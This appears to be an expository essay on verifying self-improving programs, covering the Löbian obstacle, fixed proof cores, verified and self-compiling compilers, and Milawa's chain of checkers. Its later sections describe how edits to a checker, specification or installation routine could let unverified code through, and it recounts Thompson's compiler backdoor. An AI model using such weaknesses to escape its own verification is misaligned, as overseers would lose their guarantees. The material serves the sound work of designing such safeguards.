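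One of the acts open to the parent is to start a successor and leave the archive to it. The successor uses the same theory T and follows the same rule, but it finds proofs much faster. It will carry out at most one act on the archive before midnight. Let *start* be the sentence "somebody starts the successor", and for each act b let *done(b)* be "the successor carries out b". The parent may start the successor only if it has a T-proof of start → G. The obvious way to get one is as follows, where each of the first four lines is a single statement about all acts b:

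1. T ⊢ done(b) → □(done(b) → G). *The parent inspects the successor's code and proves that it carries out an act only after its checker has accepted a proof that the act leads to G.*
2. T ⊢ □(done(b) → G) → (done(b) → G). *If T proves that the act leads to G, then it does lead to G.*
3. T ⊢ done(b) → (done(b) → G). *Lines 1 and 2, chained together.*
4. T ⊢ done(b) → G. *Line 3 uses the same condition twice, and once is enough.*
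5. T ⊢ start → G. *If the successor acts, G follows by line 4. If it does nothing, the archive stays as it was, and G holds anyway.*

Line 1 is a fact about how a program works, and the parent can establish it in the same way as a fact about a sorting routine. It amounts to "the successor has a proof that its act achieves G", but the parent needs line 4, "the successor's act achieves G". Line 2, the reflection principle for sentences of the form done(b) → G, is supposed to connect them. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for an act b only if it already proves done(b) → G for that act, which is line 4, so the parent must have the conclusion before it can use the argument.

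This failure is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent and its successor have the same axioms, rules and goal, and the parent acts on its own T-proofs. But the parent cannot use the fact that the successor will have T-proofs for its actions to prove that those actions will be good.

In at least one simple case, the parent cannot reach line 5 by any route that avoids line 2. Let the successor be a program that considers only one act, deleting the archive. It searches for a T-proof of done(delete) → G, deletes the archive if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. Assume also that T is sound and that the parent starts the successor as soon as it has a T-proof of start → G.

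This successor is harmless because it never deletes the archive. If it found its proof, it would delete the archive, making done(delete) true and G false, so T would have proved a false sentence. Since T is sound, that never happens.

But the parent can't prove that the successor is harmless. Suppose T did prove start → G. The successor can delete the archive only if somebody has started it, so T proves done(delete) → start, and therefore also done(delete) → G. That is the proof the successor is searching for. The parent would start the successor, which would then find the proof and delete the archive. Since T is sound, no proof of start → G exists.

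The obstacle makes the parent reject a successor that is in fact safe, and keep rejecting such successors for as long as it follows its rule. This causes no accidents by itself. The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a suitably weaker theory, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the last. Some repairs try to keep the logic at full strength. According to the forum post *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of these lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination, because an agent that always trusts its successors can always leave the job to them.

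### Why the parent cannot predict each act

The parent needs line 2 only because it reasons about all of the successor's possible acts at once. If it knew that the successor would run a particular merge sort on the archive at noon, it could look for its own proof that this act leads to G, without any general principle about T-proofs.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued in a 2015 paper that this cannot work for a successor more capable than its parent. They worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also published the 2013 model. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they reasoned that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and reliable reasoning about smarter future versions of oneself *Vingean reflection*.

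In the archive example, the principle follows from the difference in speed. Suppose the successor examines a billion candidate proofs an hour and the parent a million. The parent would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to simulate an hour of the successor's search and find out what it will do next. A parent that could wait that long would have little need for a successor.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten him themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this gave them a well-justified abstract belief that its moves would lead to a win. The corresponding rule in the tiling model is to mention the successor's acts only in general statements such as "for every act b". Lines 1 to 4 follow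 this rule.

The same difficulty arises even when a system builds no successor. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* points out that a chess player who models her own thinking would not spend another minute on a move if she expected her further thoughts to aim at losing, yet she cannot predict what those thoughts will be. A Gödel machine faces this problem whenever it evaluates whether to keep searching, because the search could lead to rewrites it has not yet found.

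Prediction by simulation is also only as accurate as the simulation. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would have missed this solution. A proof has the same weakness, because T's axioms about the hardware may also leave out the radio.

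An obvious objection to the whole model is that advanced AI systems are unlikely to act only on formal proofs. MIRI concedes this in its summary but defends the model on the grounds that formal proof seems to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. The usual alternative, expected utility maximization, does not respect the Vingean principle, since an agent that scores each option by its exact consequences has to work out what its successor would do. I find this defense reasonable but limited. The five-line derivation applies literally to a program that requires a T-proof before every replacement, but it is at best an analogy for a system that weighs evidence.

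### Which requirements need the reflection principle

A designer can check for the obstacle before she writes a requirement into a replacement rule. She might require any of three things of a new component:

- **Correct function:** for every input, the component's output meets the specification.
- **Valid proofs:** if the component accepts a text p as a proof of φ, then p is a T-proof of φ.
- **True conclusions:** if the component accepts some text as a proof of φ, then φ.

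Only "true conclusions" needs the reflection principle, because it concerns whatever φ is about, such as the state of the archive at midnight. The other two requirements concern what a program does with its inputs. The table applies each requirement to three replacements, assuming that T is consistent and that the new checker and the successor use all of T.

| Replacement | Correct function | Valid proofs | True conclusions |
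|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | T can prove it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New checker | T can prove it | T can prove it | T cannot prove it in general |
| Whole successor | T can prove it for tasks with a fixed specification | T can prove it | T cannot prove it in general |

For a sorting routine, the proof might go by induction on the length of the list, without using any statement about provability. Suppose the routine takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. It handles the empty list correctly, and if it sorts every list of n items correctly, then inserting one more item in the right place gives a correctly sorted list of n + 1 items.

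When the program installs the routine, it relies on T's theorems being true, but it does not have to prove that they are. Under the rule, the program installs the routine once the checker has accepted a proof of φ, so it never needs a proof of the reflection statement □φ → φ. The assurance that T's theorems are true comes from the designer, who chose T.

The specification for a new checker can be that it gives the same verdict as the old checker on every text. This is a claim about two programs, and T may well prove it. It then follows that the new checker accepts only valid proofs, but not that their conclusions are true. If T proved that the conclusions are true, and also that the new checker accepts every T-proof, it would prove □φ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem T would be inconsistent. The designer loses little by requiring only valid proofs, because if she thinks T is sound, she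 can conclude for herself that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

A formal proof of "true conclusions" requires an added assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle for HOL, a higher-order logic, and implemented it in the proof assistant HOL4. The principle rests on a theorem, proved within HOL, that every formula HOL proves is true in all models. That theorem depends on an extra assumption, which they call unavoidable. They reduced this assumption to a large-cardinal assumption, namely that an extremely large infinite set exists.

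For a whole successor, "valid proofs" means that it acts only on T-proofs, which is line 1 of the derivation. "True conclusions" means that its actions achieve what it has proved they will, which is line 4. But the parent can still prove that the successor will achieve a goal if something other than the successor's proofs guarantees it. If the hardware keeps a second copy of the archive on a disk that the successor cannot write to, T can prove from the hardware axioms that this copy will survive, whatever the successor proves or does.

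Requirements are rarely labeled by whether they need self-trust. To find out, we can write down the informal reason why a requirement should hold and look for a step from "the component has accepted a proof of this" to "this is so". For the Gödel machine, this step appears in the reason why a faster searcher should be worth having, although the target theorem looks like a case of "correct function" because it only compares two numbers.

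The same question arises for newer proposals. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that programs able to inspect and modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. If the property is that no modification alters the log file, the gate can require a proof that each modification leaves the file unchanged, and the designer can prove that the file is safe as long as the accepted proofs are correct. But if the system itself must prove in T that the file is safe, on the grounds that every later modification will come with a T-proof, it needs line 2 again.

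## Keeping the proof checker fixed and replacing everything else

If the four-part program never replaces its checker, it never has to prove "true conclusions". It can still replace the sorting routine, the scheduler and the compiler any number of times, because for them a proof of correct function is enough. Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, has proposed this arrangement for self-improving AI. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), he suggests that researchers practise on a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into the machine code a processor runs. The compiler would repeatedly compile itself, search large numbers of alternative programs in parallel, and come with a machine-checked proof that its output is correct.

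A reader of the post commented that safe self-improvement requires a solution to the Löbian obstacle, and hoped to build one on Willard's theories that prove their own consistency. Chlipala replied that a single deduction system, chosen at the start, is enough. It consists of a syntax for formulas and proofs and an algorithm for checking proofs. Every later artifact comes with a proof in this system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody has to develop a new system or prove one consistent.

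The *proof core* consists of the logic, the proof checker, the specification and the routine that installs accepted replacements. A *fixed core* is a proof core that no replacement made by the system may alter.

### The guarantee for any number of replacements

With a fixed core, a replacement starts with a new component c, which is a string of bytes, and a text p. The installation routine writes down the sentence Spec(c), which states that those bytes meet the specification for their role. The checker then tests whether p is a T-proof of Spec(c). If it is, the routine installs exactly those bytes, and if not, the old component stays. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

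- **Start.** Every component meets its specification when the program first runs.
- **Checker.** If the checker accepts p as a proof of Spec(c), then p is a T-proof of Spec(c).
- **Soundness.** If T proves Spec(c), then Spec(c) is true.
- **Installation.** Components change only through the installation routine, which installs c only after the checker has accepted a proof of Spec(c). Nothing changes the core.

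**Claim.** After any number of replacements, every installed component meets its specification.

The proof is by induction on the number of replacements. With no replacements, the claim is the start assumption. Suppose it holds after n replacements, and the next one installs c. By the installation assumption, the checker has accepted a proof of Spec(c). By the checker assumption, T proves Spec(c), and by the soundness assumption, Spec(c) is true. The other components are the same as before, so they still meet their specifications. The claim therefore holds after n + 1 replacements. ∎

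In the archive example, the parent had to infer "Spec(c) is true" from "T proves Spec(c)" inside T, which Löb's theorem prevents. Here the designer makes that inference outside T, once, for all future replacements. At each replacement the program needs only a T-proof of Spec(c), so Löb's theorem never blocks a step. If the designer is right about the four assumptions, every later replacement is as safe as the first.

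The designer may need to assume less than the full soundness of T. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine c is that, for every list, it outputs the sorted list within a stated number of steps. If c failed on some list, T could prove this by calculation, so if T had also proved Spec(c), T would be inconsistent. For specifications with a time limit, the designer only has to believe that T is consistent. If the specification requires only that the routine eventually outputs the sorted list, Σ1-soundness is enough. A proof of Spec(c) in T then gives a proof, for each list, that c outputs the sorted list at some step. This is a Σ1 statement, so it is true if T is Σ1-sound.

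Σ1-soundness is also enough for Chlipala's alternative, in which a component comes with a T-proof of □Spec(c) instead of a T-proof of Spec(c). This can save a lot of work, because T might prove once that a certain procedure turns any proof about a program into a proof about its compiled version, and the system would then never have to run the procedure. Consistency is not enough, because PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but it proves □Spec(c) for every c, so a program that accepted such proofs would install any component.

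Something must prevent changes to the core. Hardware that blocks writes to the core's memory would be enough. Otherwise, every component's specification must forbid writing to that memory. The induction must then use the fact that the components already installed meet their specifications and therefore leave the core unchanged.

The only requirement on the component that searches for candidates and proofs is that it not modify the core, because everything it outputs goes through the checker. The program could replace this component with an untested neural network without weakening the guarantee. At worst, the program would stop finding replacements.

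The claim also doesn't cover whether the program gets better. Unlike a Gödel machine, the four-part program doesn't have to prove that a rewrite is worth making. It can prove that a new scheduler is correct and then time it to see whether it is faster. If the timings are misleading, the program ends up with a scheduler that is slow but still correct.

### A compiler that compiles its own next version

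A compiler is correct if the machine code it outputs always behaves like the program it received. Myreen (2018), in *Verified compilers*, a university lecture, gives an example small enough to show in full. The source language has only numbers, variables and sums. The machine has numbered registers, each holding one number, and three instructions: Const stores a number in a register, Move copies one register to another, and Add stores the sum of two registers in a register. The compiler takes an expression and a register number n, and outputs code that puts the value of the expression into register n:

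- compile(number k, n) = Const n k
- compile(variable v, n) = Move n v
- compile(a + b, n) = compile(a, n), then compile(b, n + 1), then Add n n (n + 1)

If register 0 holds the variable x, compiling x + 3 with n = 1 gives `Move 1 0`, `Const 2 3`, and `Add 1 1 2`. When x is 4, register 1 ends up holding 7.

The correctness theorem states that, for every expression, the code leaves the expression's value in register n and all lower registers unchanged, provided that n is higher than the number of any register that holds a variable. The proof is by induction on the expression. For a sum a + b, the code for a puts the value of a in register n. The code for b then puts the value of b in register n + 1 without changing any lower register, so the value of a is still in register n. Finally, the add instruction puts their sum in register n.

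A compiler that can compile itself needs a much richer language, but its theorem has the same form. Let Spec(m) be the sentence "for every source program s, the machine code m, given s, outputs machine code that behaves like s". Let m₀ be the machine code of the current compiler. Somebody now writes S₁, the source text of an improved compiler that does constant folding, which means that it replaces a sum such as 2 + 3 with 5 while compiling. The current compiler translates S₁ into machine code m₁. The proof that m₁ is a correct compiler goes as follows:

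1. T ⊢ Spec(m₀). *The designer proves this once, before the first round.*
2. T ⊢ for every source program s, S₁, given s, outputs machine code that behaves like s. *Whoever proposes S₁ supplies this proof. For constant folding, the new part is that "load 5" has the same result as "load 2, load 3, add".*
3. T ⊢ m₁ behaves like S₁. *This is line 1 with S₁ as the source program, together with the calculation that m₀ turns S₁ into m₁.*
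4. T ⊢ Spec(m₁). *By line 3, m₁ gives the same output as S₁, and by line 2 that output is correct.*

Correctness carries over because the theorem about the old compiler covers every source program, including the new compiler's source text. Line 4 has the same form as line 1, so m₁ can replace m₀ in the next round. Chlipala describes the resulting proof as the original correctness theorem combined with instances of it for successive versions of the compiler's source code.

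Some rounds can reuse line 2. The old compiler did no constant folding, so m₁ may still contain sums that a compiler with constant folding would have computed in advance. If m₁ compiles S₁ again, the result, m₂, may run faster. Line 2 is about S₁, so it remains valid, and this round needs only a new instance of line 3. A different source text S₂ would need its own proof for line 2, and most of the work of verifying a real compiler goes into proofs of that kind.

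None of the four lines contains □. In line 3, T uses Spec(m₀), which it has already proved, whereas the parent in the archive example had to reason about whatever its successor might prove later.

The program has to require line 4, which is about machine code, as well as line 2, which is about source text. Chlipala recounts an attack that Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. An attacker changes a compiler's source text so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and copies the malicious code into the output whenever it compiles itself. The attacker compiles and installs this version, then restores the original source text. Compilers later built on that system keep inserting the backdoor, although it appears in no source text. The restored source text may well satisfy line 2, but the attacked program's machine code no longer behaves like its source text,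 so Spec(m₀) is false and a sound T cannot prove line 1.

### CakeML and CompCert

The compiler for CakeML, a language in the ML family, has gone through a round much like this one. In *CakeML*, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) report what they believe to be the first *bootstrapping* of a formally verified compiler, meaning they applied the compiler to itself. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in the logic of the proof assistant HOL4. A tool translated this function into CakeML source code and proved that the code computes the function. They then had HOL4 evaluate the compiler on its own source code by logical inference, producing a theorem of the form "compile(source code) = these bytes". This theorem and the compiler's correctness theorem together imply that the bytes implement the compiler.

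In this method HOL4 does the work of m₀. The method uses no earlier compiled version of CakeML, so Thompson's attacker has none to tamper with. But HOL4 itself runs as compiled code, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore depend on another compiler. They also rely on the soundness of HOL4, their formal description of the processor, and a small amount of code for setup, input and output.

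The 2014 compiler compiled most of itself only to an intermediate code, for which the team had a separate verified translation to machine code. Tan and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, took the whole compiler down to machine code. The translation into source code took roughly 9 hours and the evaluation between 24 and 30. One stage, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, was too slow to evaluate in full inside the logic, so an ordinary program outside HOL4 proposed a register assignment and HOL4 only checked that it was valid. The result is still a theorem with no extra assumptions, and it is a small example of how a fixed core can use the output of an unverified program.

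Tan and colleagues used the correctness theorem once, to show that the machine code implements the compiler. They did not prove that a program compiled by that machine code behaves like its source. The compiler's output includes unverified assembly code that sets up memory, and verifying it would require a formal description of how an operating system links and loads programs. The 2014 version had a proof of this kind because it compiled and ran programs within one verified interactive session.

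CakeML is good evidence that the four lines are feasible for a realistic compiler, but much weaker evidence that a machine could go through many rounds alone, since people developed the compiler and its correctness proofs. Myreen says the 2014 system took four people two years. Others have since bootstrapped verified compilers elsewhere. *We bootstrapped a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq* (2025) claims the first standalone bootstrapping of a verified compiler in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

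CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself because it accepts programs in C, but its developers wrote it in Rocq's own language. Its source text is therefore not one of the programs its theorem covers, and line 3 has no instance for it. To get a program they can run, the developers use a Rocq feature that converts the compiler into the programming language OCaml, and then compile the result with OCaml's ordinary compiler. Their theorem covers neither step. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) analyzes where errors could still lead to incorrect code. Possible sources include the formal descriptions of the source and target languages and the techniques for calling outside algorithms from within the compiler.

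CompCert's proof still makes a measurable difference. Myreen quotes a 2011 study by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In the verified part of CompCert, however, they found no wrong-code errors after about six CPU-years of testing.

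### Small trusted cores

Designers of proof assistants have long tried to make the part that everyone has to trust as small as possible. This works because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

HOL4 takes its design from LCF, a system that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains this design, in which "theorem" is a protected data type whose values can be created only by a small set of trusted functions corresponding to the rules of the logic. One such function takes the theorems φ → χ and φ and returns the theorem χ, and it reports an error if given anything else. All other code, including programs that search for proofs, has to obtain its theorems through these functions, so a faulty search program may crash or run forever, but it cannot create a theorem that the rules don't allow. The trusted part of HOL4, its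 *kernel*, had about 1,000 lines of code in 2014, according to Kumar and colleagues.

The other classic design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets it by producing complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, follows this design. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), a person, an automated tactic or an AI may search for a Lean proof, and a small kernel always checks the result.

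An LCF-style prover depends on its programming language to protect the theorem type, and some languages do this better than others. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a 234-line teaching checker written in Python, where a programmer can define an object that counts as equal to any other. The checker has to test the exact type of each object so that nobody can pass off such an object as the required conclusion.

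A program that replaces its own compiler has a reason to prefer written-out proofs. An LCF-style prover's protection depends on the compiler and the rest of the language's implementation, which the program may replace. With a written-out proof, the program needs only a checker whose machine code stays the same. It can also keep the proof and check it again later.

George Necula applied the same idea to software from strangers in the 1990s and called it *proof-carrying code*. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* (Chlipala, 2026) describes it. A developer sends software together with a proof that it meets the recipient's requirements, and the recipient checks the proof before running the software. The developer is better placed to write the proof because she knows why the software works. The recipient doesn't have to trust her, or even know who she is. Most of the early work concerned memory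 safety, the requirement that a program access only the memory it has permission to use. In a self-improving system with a fixed core, the rest of the system takes the developer's role and the core takes the recipient's.

The work on proof-carrying code also produced an alternative to the verified compiler, the *certifying* compiler. It outputs a proof along with each program it compiles, so nobody has to prove anything about the compiler itself. A system with a fixed core could then install a new compiler without proving line 2, as long as the core checks a proof for every program that the compiler outputs. However, the compiler may fail to produce a proof for some programs. Myreen calls verified compilers robust but inflexible, and proof-producing ones more flexible but sometimes fragile.

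*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel and colleagues, 2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code in which the logic, the safety requirement and the checker together take fewer than 2,700 lines. Because this count includes a specification as well as a checker, it is closer to the size of a whole proof core but not directly comparable with HOL4's. A person can read a few thousand lines carefully, though code this short can still be wrong.

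Some current tools apply this approach to code and proofs written by AI. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. In a case study, the programs provably avoided a common flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. *Comparator* (2025), from leanprover, the organization that publishes Lean, checks Lean proofs from untrusted sources. The user sets the theorem and the permitted axioms in advance. The tool runs the submission in a sandbox, then passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, optionally, to a second, independently written kernel. This setup in effect fixes the logic, the checker and the specification. The developers warned in 2025 that nobody had yet independently tested how well Comparator withstands malicious submissions.

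### What has to stay fixed

The induction uses every part of the core, so being able to edit just one part is enough to break it.

If the program is allowed to add axioms to its logic, it might add □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in the enlarged theory. Proofs would be easier to find if it could assume that its own theorems are true. But by Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every sentence, so the soundness assumption fails. The checker would still work correctly, yet it would accept a proof that a scheduler that deletes the archive meets its specification.

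If the program may edit its checker, it might make the checker faster by having it store the sentences it has already accepted. To save memory, the new checker could store only a 16-bit fingerprint of each sentence and accept any sentence whose fingerprint is on file. There are only 65,536 fingerprints, so after the checker has accepted 6,500 sentences, it will accept roughly one in ten of all other sentences without proof, and the checker assumption fails. The program could have caught this by first requiring a proof that the new checker gives the same verdicts as the old one.

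The checker's machine code can also change while its source text stays the same, if the program recompiles the checker whenever it gets a new compiler. The old checker approves the compiler that builds the new one, so one mistaken approval could corrupt every later approval. A designer who wants a fixed checker should therefore keep its machine code unchanged.

An edit to the specification can do damage even when every proof is valid. If an edit removes "the same items" from the sorting routine's specification and leaves only "in increasing order", a routine that always outputs the empty list satisfies the new specification, because an empty list contains no items out of order. T can easily prove this, and all four assumptions still hold, so the induction works. But it now guarantees only that the output is in increasing order, which is useless if items can be missing.

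The installation routine contains no logic, but it belongs in the core because changing it can let the program install unverified code. Suppose the routine copies each candidate into protected memory, has the checker examine a proof about that copy, and installs the copy. A replacement shortens the routine by removing the protected copy, so it reads the candidate from a file for the check and reads the file again to install it. If another component can change the file between the two reads, the program may install code that nobody has proved anything about, even though the checker accepted a valid proof of a true sentence about the original file.

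## Replacing the checker with a faster one for the same logic

The four-part program could block the fingerprint checker by requiring every new checker to accept exactly the same proofs as the old one, but that would also rule out most useful improvements. A new checker can save some time by processing the old proofs faster. It can save far more by accepting shorter proofs, in which one line replaces a hundred. The old checker rejects those proofs, so the new checker would not meet the requirement.

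A *same-logic replacement* is a new checker that accepts only statements the old theory already proves. Let C(p, φ) mean "the new checker accepts the text p as a proof of φ". Before the replacement, the old checker must accept a T-proof of the following sentence:

**Obligation.** For every text p and every sentence φ, C(p, φ) → □φ.

The text p doesn't have to be a T-proof, as long as T has some proof of φ. The obligation ends in □φ, so it is a claim about which proofs exist. Proving the "true conclusions" requirement requires the reflection principle because that requirement ends in φ itself.

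### Why T can prove the obligation

The proof shows how to turn every short proof into a long one. A small example comes from Milawa, a theorem prover described below. Davis and Moore (2009), in *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover*, list the rules of its first checker. One allows ¬A ∨ A as a line for any A. Another, called *cut*, goes from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C to B ∨ C. No rule swaps the two sides of an "or", so suppose a new checker also accepts the step from A ∨ B to B ∨ A. The old rules can do the same work:

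1. A ∨ B. *This is the line that the swap starts from.*
2. ¬A ∨ A. *The first rule allows this line.*
3. B ∨ A. *Cut, applied to lines 1 and 2, with A in the place of C.*

T can now prove the obligation by induction on the number of lines in p. Suppose every line so far has a T-proof. If the next line follows by an old rule, adding it to the T-proofs of the lines it depends on gives a T-proof of it. If it follows by a swap, adding lines 2 and 3 does the same. So every line has a T-proof, including the last one, φ.

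This argument is only about how symbols are arranged, and T never has to prove that A ∨ B is true. A similar induction for "true conclusions" would have to establish that every line is true, but T has a formula only for provability, not for the truth of all its sentences. The induction fails for the fingerprint checker, as it should, because a line accepted only for its matching fingerprint may have no T-proof.

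### What the designer still has to assume

Suppose the program installs the new checker, and the checker accepts a text p as a proof of φ. T proves C(p, φ) by calculation, so by the obligation it also proves □φ. But to conclude that T proves φ, the designer has to assume that T is Σ1-sound, just as she does when a component comes with a proof of □Spec(c). Consistency again isn't enough, because PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves the obligation even for a checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything.

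Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, makes the same point about a rule that lets a prover infer φ once it has proved □φ. If T is Σ1-sound, the rule adds no new theorems, but T cannot prove this about itself. Harrison also shows that Löb's theorem causes a contradiction if a designer redefines □ to include proofs that use the new rule, with a single □ covering every use, including uses inside proofs about proofs. T would then prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □φ, T would prove □φ for every φ, and the rule would let it infer every φ, making T inconsistent.

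The designer avoids this by letting □ refer to the original checker's proofs in every obligation, so the program can replace the checker repeatedly. If the second checker accepts a proof of the obligation for a third, T proves that obligation, and so T proves whatever the third checker accepts. Every replacement relies on the same assumption, that T is Σ1-sound, so a long series needs no stronger assumption about the logic than the first replacement does. The induction for a fixed core still works, with its checker assumption weakened to "if the checker accepts p as a proof of Spec(c), then T proves Spec(c)".

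A more cautious designer can avoid having to prove anything about the new checker by requiring it to write out a full T-proof of everything it accepts, which the old checker then rechecks. The step from □φ to φ is no longer needed, because the proof of φ is there to inspect. But the program has to build, store and check all those proofs. With a same-logic replacement, as Moore puts it in *Milawa*, the full proof "does not have to be generated", because there is already a proof that it exists. Which option is better depends mostly on how long the full proofs are.

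### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa is the most thorough test of same-logic replacement. Jared Davis built it at the University of Texas at Austin and describes it in his doctoral thesis, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). Its logic is a simplified version of the one used by ACL2, an established prover for hardware and software verification. Functions in the logic always return an answer, and proofs can use induction.

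The first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most basic steps. Davis wrote it as plainly as he could so that people could compare it with the rules of the logic. It is part of a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). The kernel also contains commands for adding definitions, recording theorems and switching to a new checker. The kernel switches only after the current checker has accepted a proof of the new checker's *fidelity*, which is Davis's name for the requirement that every formula the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof.

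Ten switches lead from Level 1 to Level 11, and each level still accepts all the steps of the levels below it:

- **Level 2** adds simple rules for "or" and "not", such as the swap. One of them, which moves brackets inside a longer formula, replaces 126 Level 1 steps.
- **Level 3** adds rules for equality and for "if … then … else".
- **Levels 4 to 7** build up to splitting a goal into cases in a single step.
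- **Levels 8 to 10** add rewriting, which simplifies a formula by applying equations that the system has already proved.
- **Level 11** accepts a whole plan, such as "split into cases, then rewrite", as one step. By this point the checker is an automatic theorem prover.

Davis wrote the final prover before he had verified any of the levels. He worked out the fidelity argument in ACL2, using about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas, and then had the unverified Milawa prover find the proofs again. Milawa translated them into Level 1 proofs for the fidelity of Level 2, Level 2 proofs for the fidelity of Level 3, and so on. A bug in ACL2 or in the unverified prover could have made a translation fail, but it could not have made a correct checker accept a false fidelity claim. Davis compares using a prover to verify itself to asking someone whether they ever lie. In Milawa, each level instead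 checks the fidelity proof for the next, starting with Level 1, a program that people can read.

He needed the intermediate levels because a Level 1 proof of the final prover's fidelity was far too large for his computers to build. The table shows how much the proofs of two of the lemmas shrink at higher levels, the first about a rule for logical equivalence and the second about the rule for evaluating expressions. Sizes are in millions of *conses*, the two-part memory cells from which Lisp builds its data.

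| Level | First lemma: size | First lemma: checking time | Second lemma: size | Second lemma: checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 s | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | 441 | 2,968 s | 8,289 | 31,451 s |
| 4 | 62 | 433 s | 1,117 | 2,816 s |
| 8 | 76 | 50 s | 171 | 1,430 s |
| 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 s | 27 | 163 s |

Level 11 checks the first lemma about 900 times faster than Level 1 does. The Level 1 proof of the second lemma had passed 25 billion conses when it filled the computer's 32 GB of memory. Even at Level 11, checking the first lemma still takes about as long as finding its proof (12.3 seconds), because the checker has to redo the rewriting.

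The full sequence, including a few sample proofs at Level 11, contains 13,563 theorems. Their proofs total about 131 billion conses but take up only 8.4 GB on disk, because the files store repeated parts once. Davis checked them on four computers with several Lisp systems, to reduce the risk that a fault in one machine or compiler would let a bad proof through. Eleven runs finished, the fastest in 19 hours on a laptop and the slowest in 13 days. Other runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

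These sizes depend a lot on how the proofs are organized. One attempt at a Level 6 proof reached 78 billion conses because a case distinction kept multiplying. Davis cut the proof to 759 million conses by hiding that distinction inside a single function. The main programming and proving took him about two and a half years. Milawa therefore shows that a checker can be replaced ten times within the same logic, but not that a machine could design the checkers or organize the proofs without help.

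Milawa also keeps most of its proof core fixed. The logic, the fidelity requirement and the switching command never change. The definition of a Level 1 proof stays in use even after the kernel stops running the Level 1 checker, because every fidelity claim refers to it.

### Down to the machine code

Davis's fidelity proofs are about functions in Milawa's logic, and in 2009 he had to trust ordinary Lisp systems to translate those functions into the machine code that a computer runs. These systems are much larger than the kernel, and a mistake in one of them could make a checker with a correct fidelity proof accept a false statement.

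Davis and Magnus Myreen closed this gap by using the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that a new Lisp system called Jitawa runs the source code correctly. Jitawa has 8,200 lines of verified machine code and compiles Lisp functions while it runs, so the proof also covers how it executes the later checkers. Together, these results show that any statement the kernel reports as proved is true, whatever checkers it has switched to. The kernel may instead stop with an error message, for example when it runs out of memory.

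This result is stronger than fidelity, which only guarantees that a Level 1 proof exists. HOL4 can prove it because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. A designer who relies on the result doesn't have to assume separately that Milawa's logic is Σ1-sound, but she does have to trust HOL4. *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2016) lists further assumptions: the operating system, the hardware, the formal description of the processor, and the 200 unverified lines of C that start Jitawa.

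The full sequence of proofs took 16 hours on a leading Lisp system and 128 hours on Jitawa, the verified system, whose compiler does almost no optimization. But a new checker that is 900 times faster on some proofs would still give a large gain on those proofs when run on a system that is eight times slower.

### Harrison's case against verified checkers

Harrison argued in 1995 that in practice theorem provers seldom need a faster replacement checker for the same logic, because ordinary programs that produce full proofs are fast enough. He was defending the LCF design, in which a small kernel carries out every basic step. He found that critics who had long called LCF too slow for large problems offered almost no evidence for this.

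His main point is that finding a proof usually takes much longer than writing it out. A program may search through millions of formulas for a contradiction, but the path to the contradiction is often short. Only that path has to go through the kernel, and the search can use any method. A program can often save further steps by proving a general theorem once and applying it to each new case.

To test this, Harrison chose a hard case, binary decision diagrams, which are compact representations of true-or-false functions. Hardware verifiers use them to check very large formulas. The usual programs for them depend on shared data structures that are awkward to imitate with logical steps. His proof-producing version was about 40 times slower than a direct one, which he considered significant but not outrageous. He conceded that arithmetic on large numbers might slow down much more, because a processor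 can add two numbers directly while the kernel has to derive the answer.

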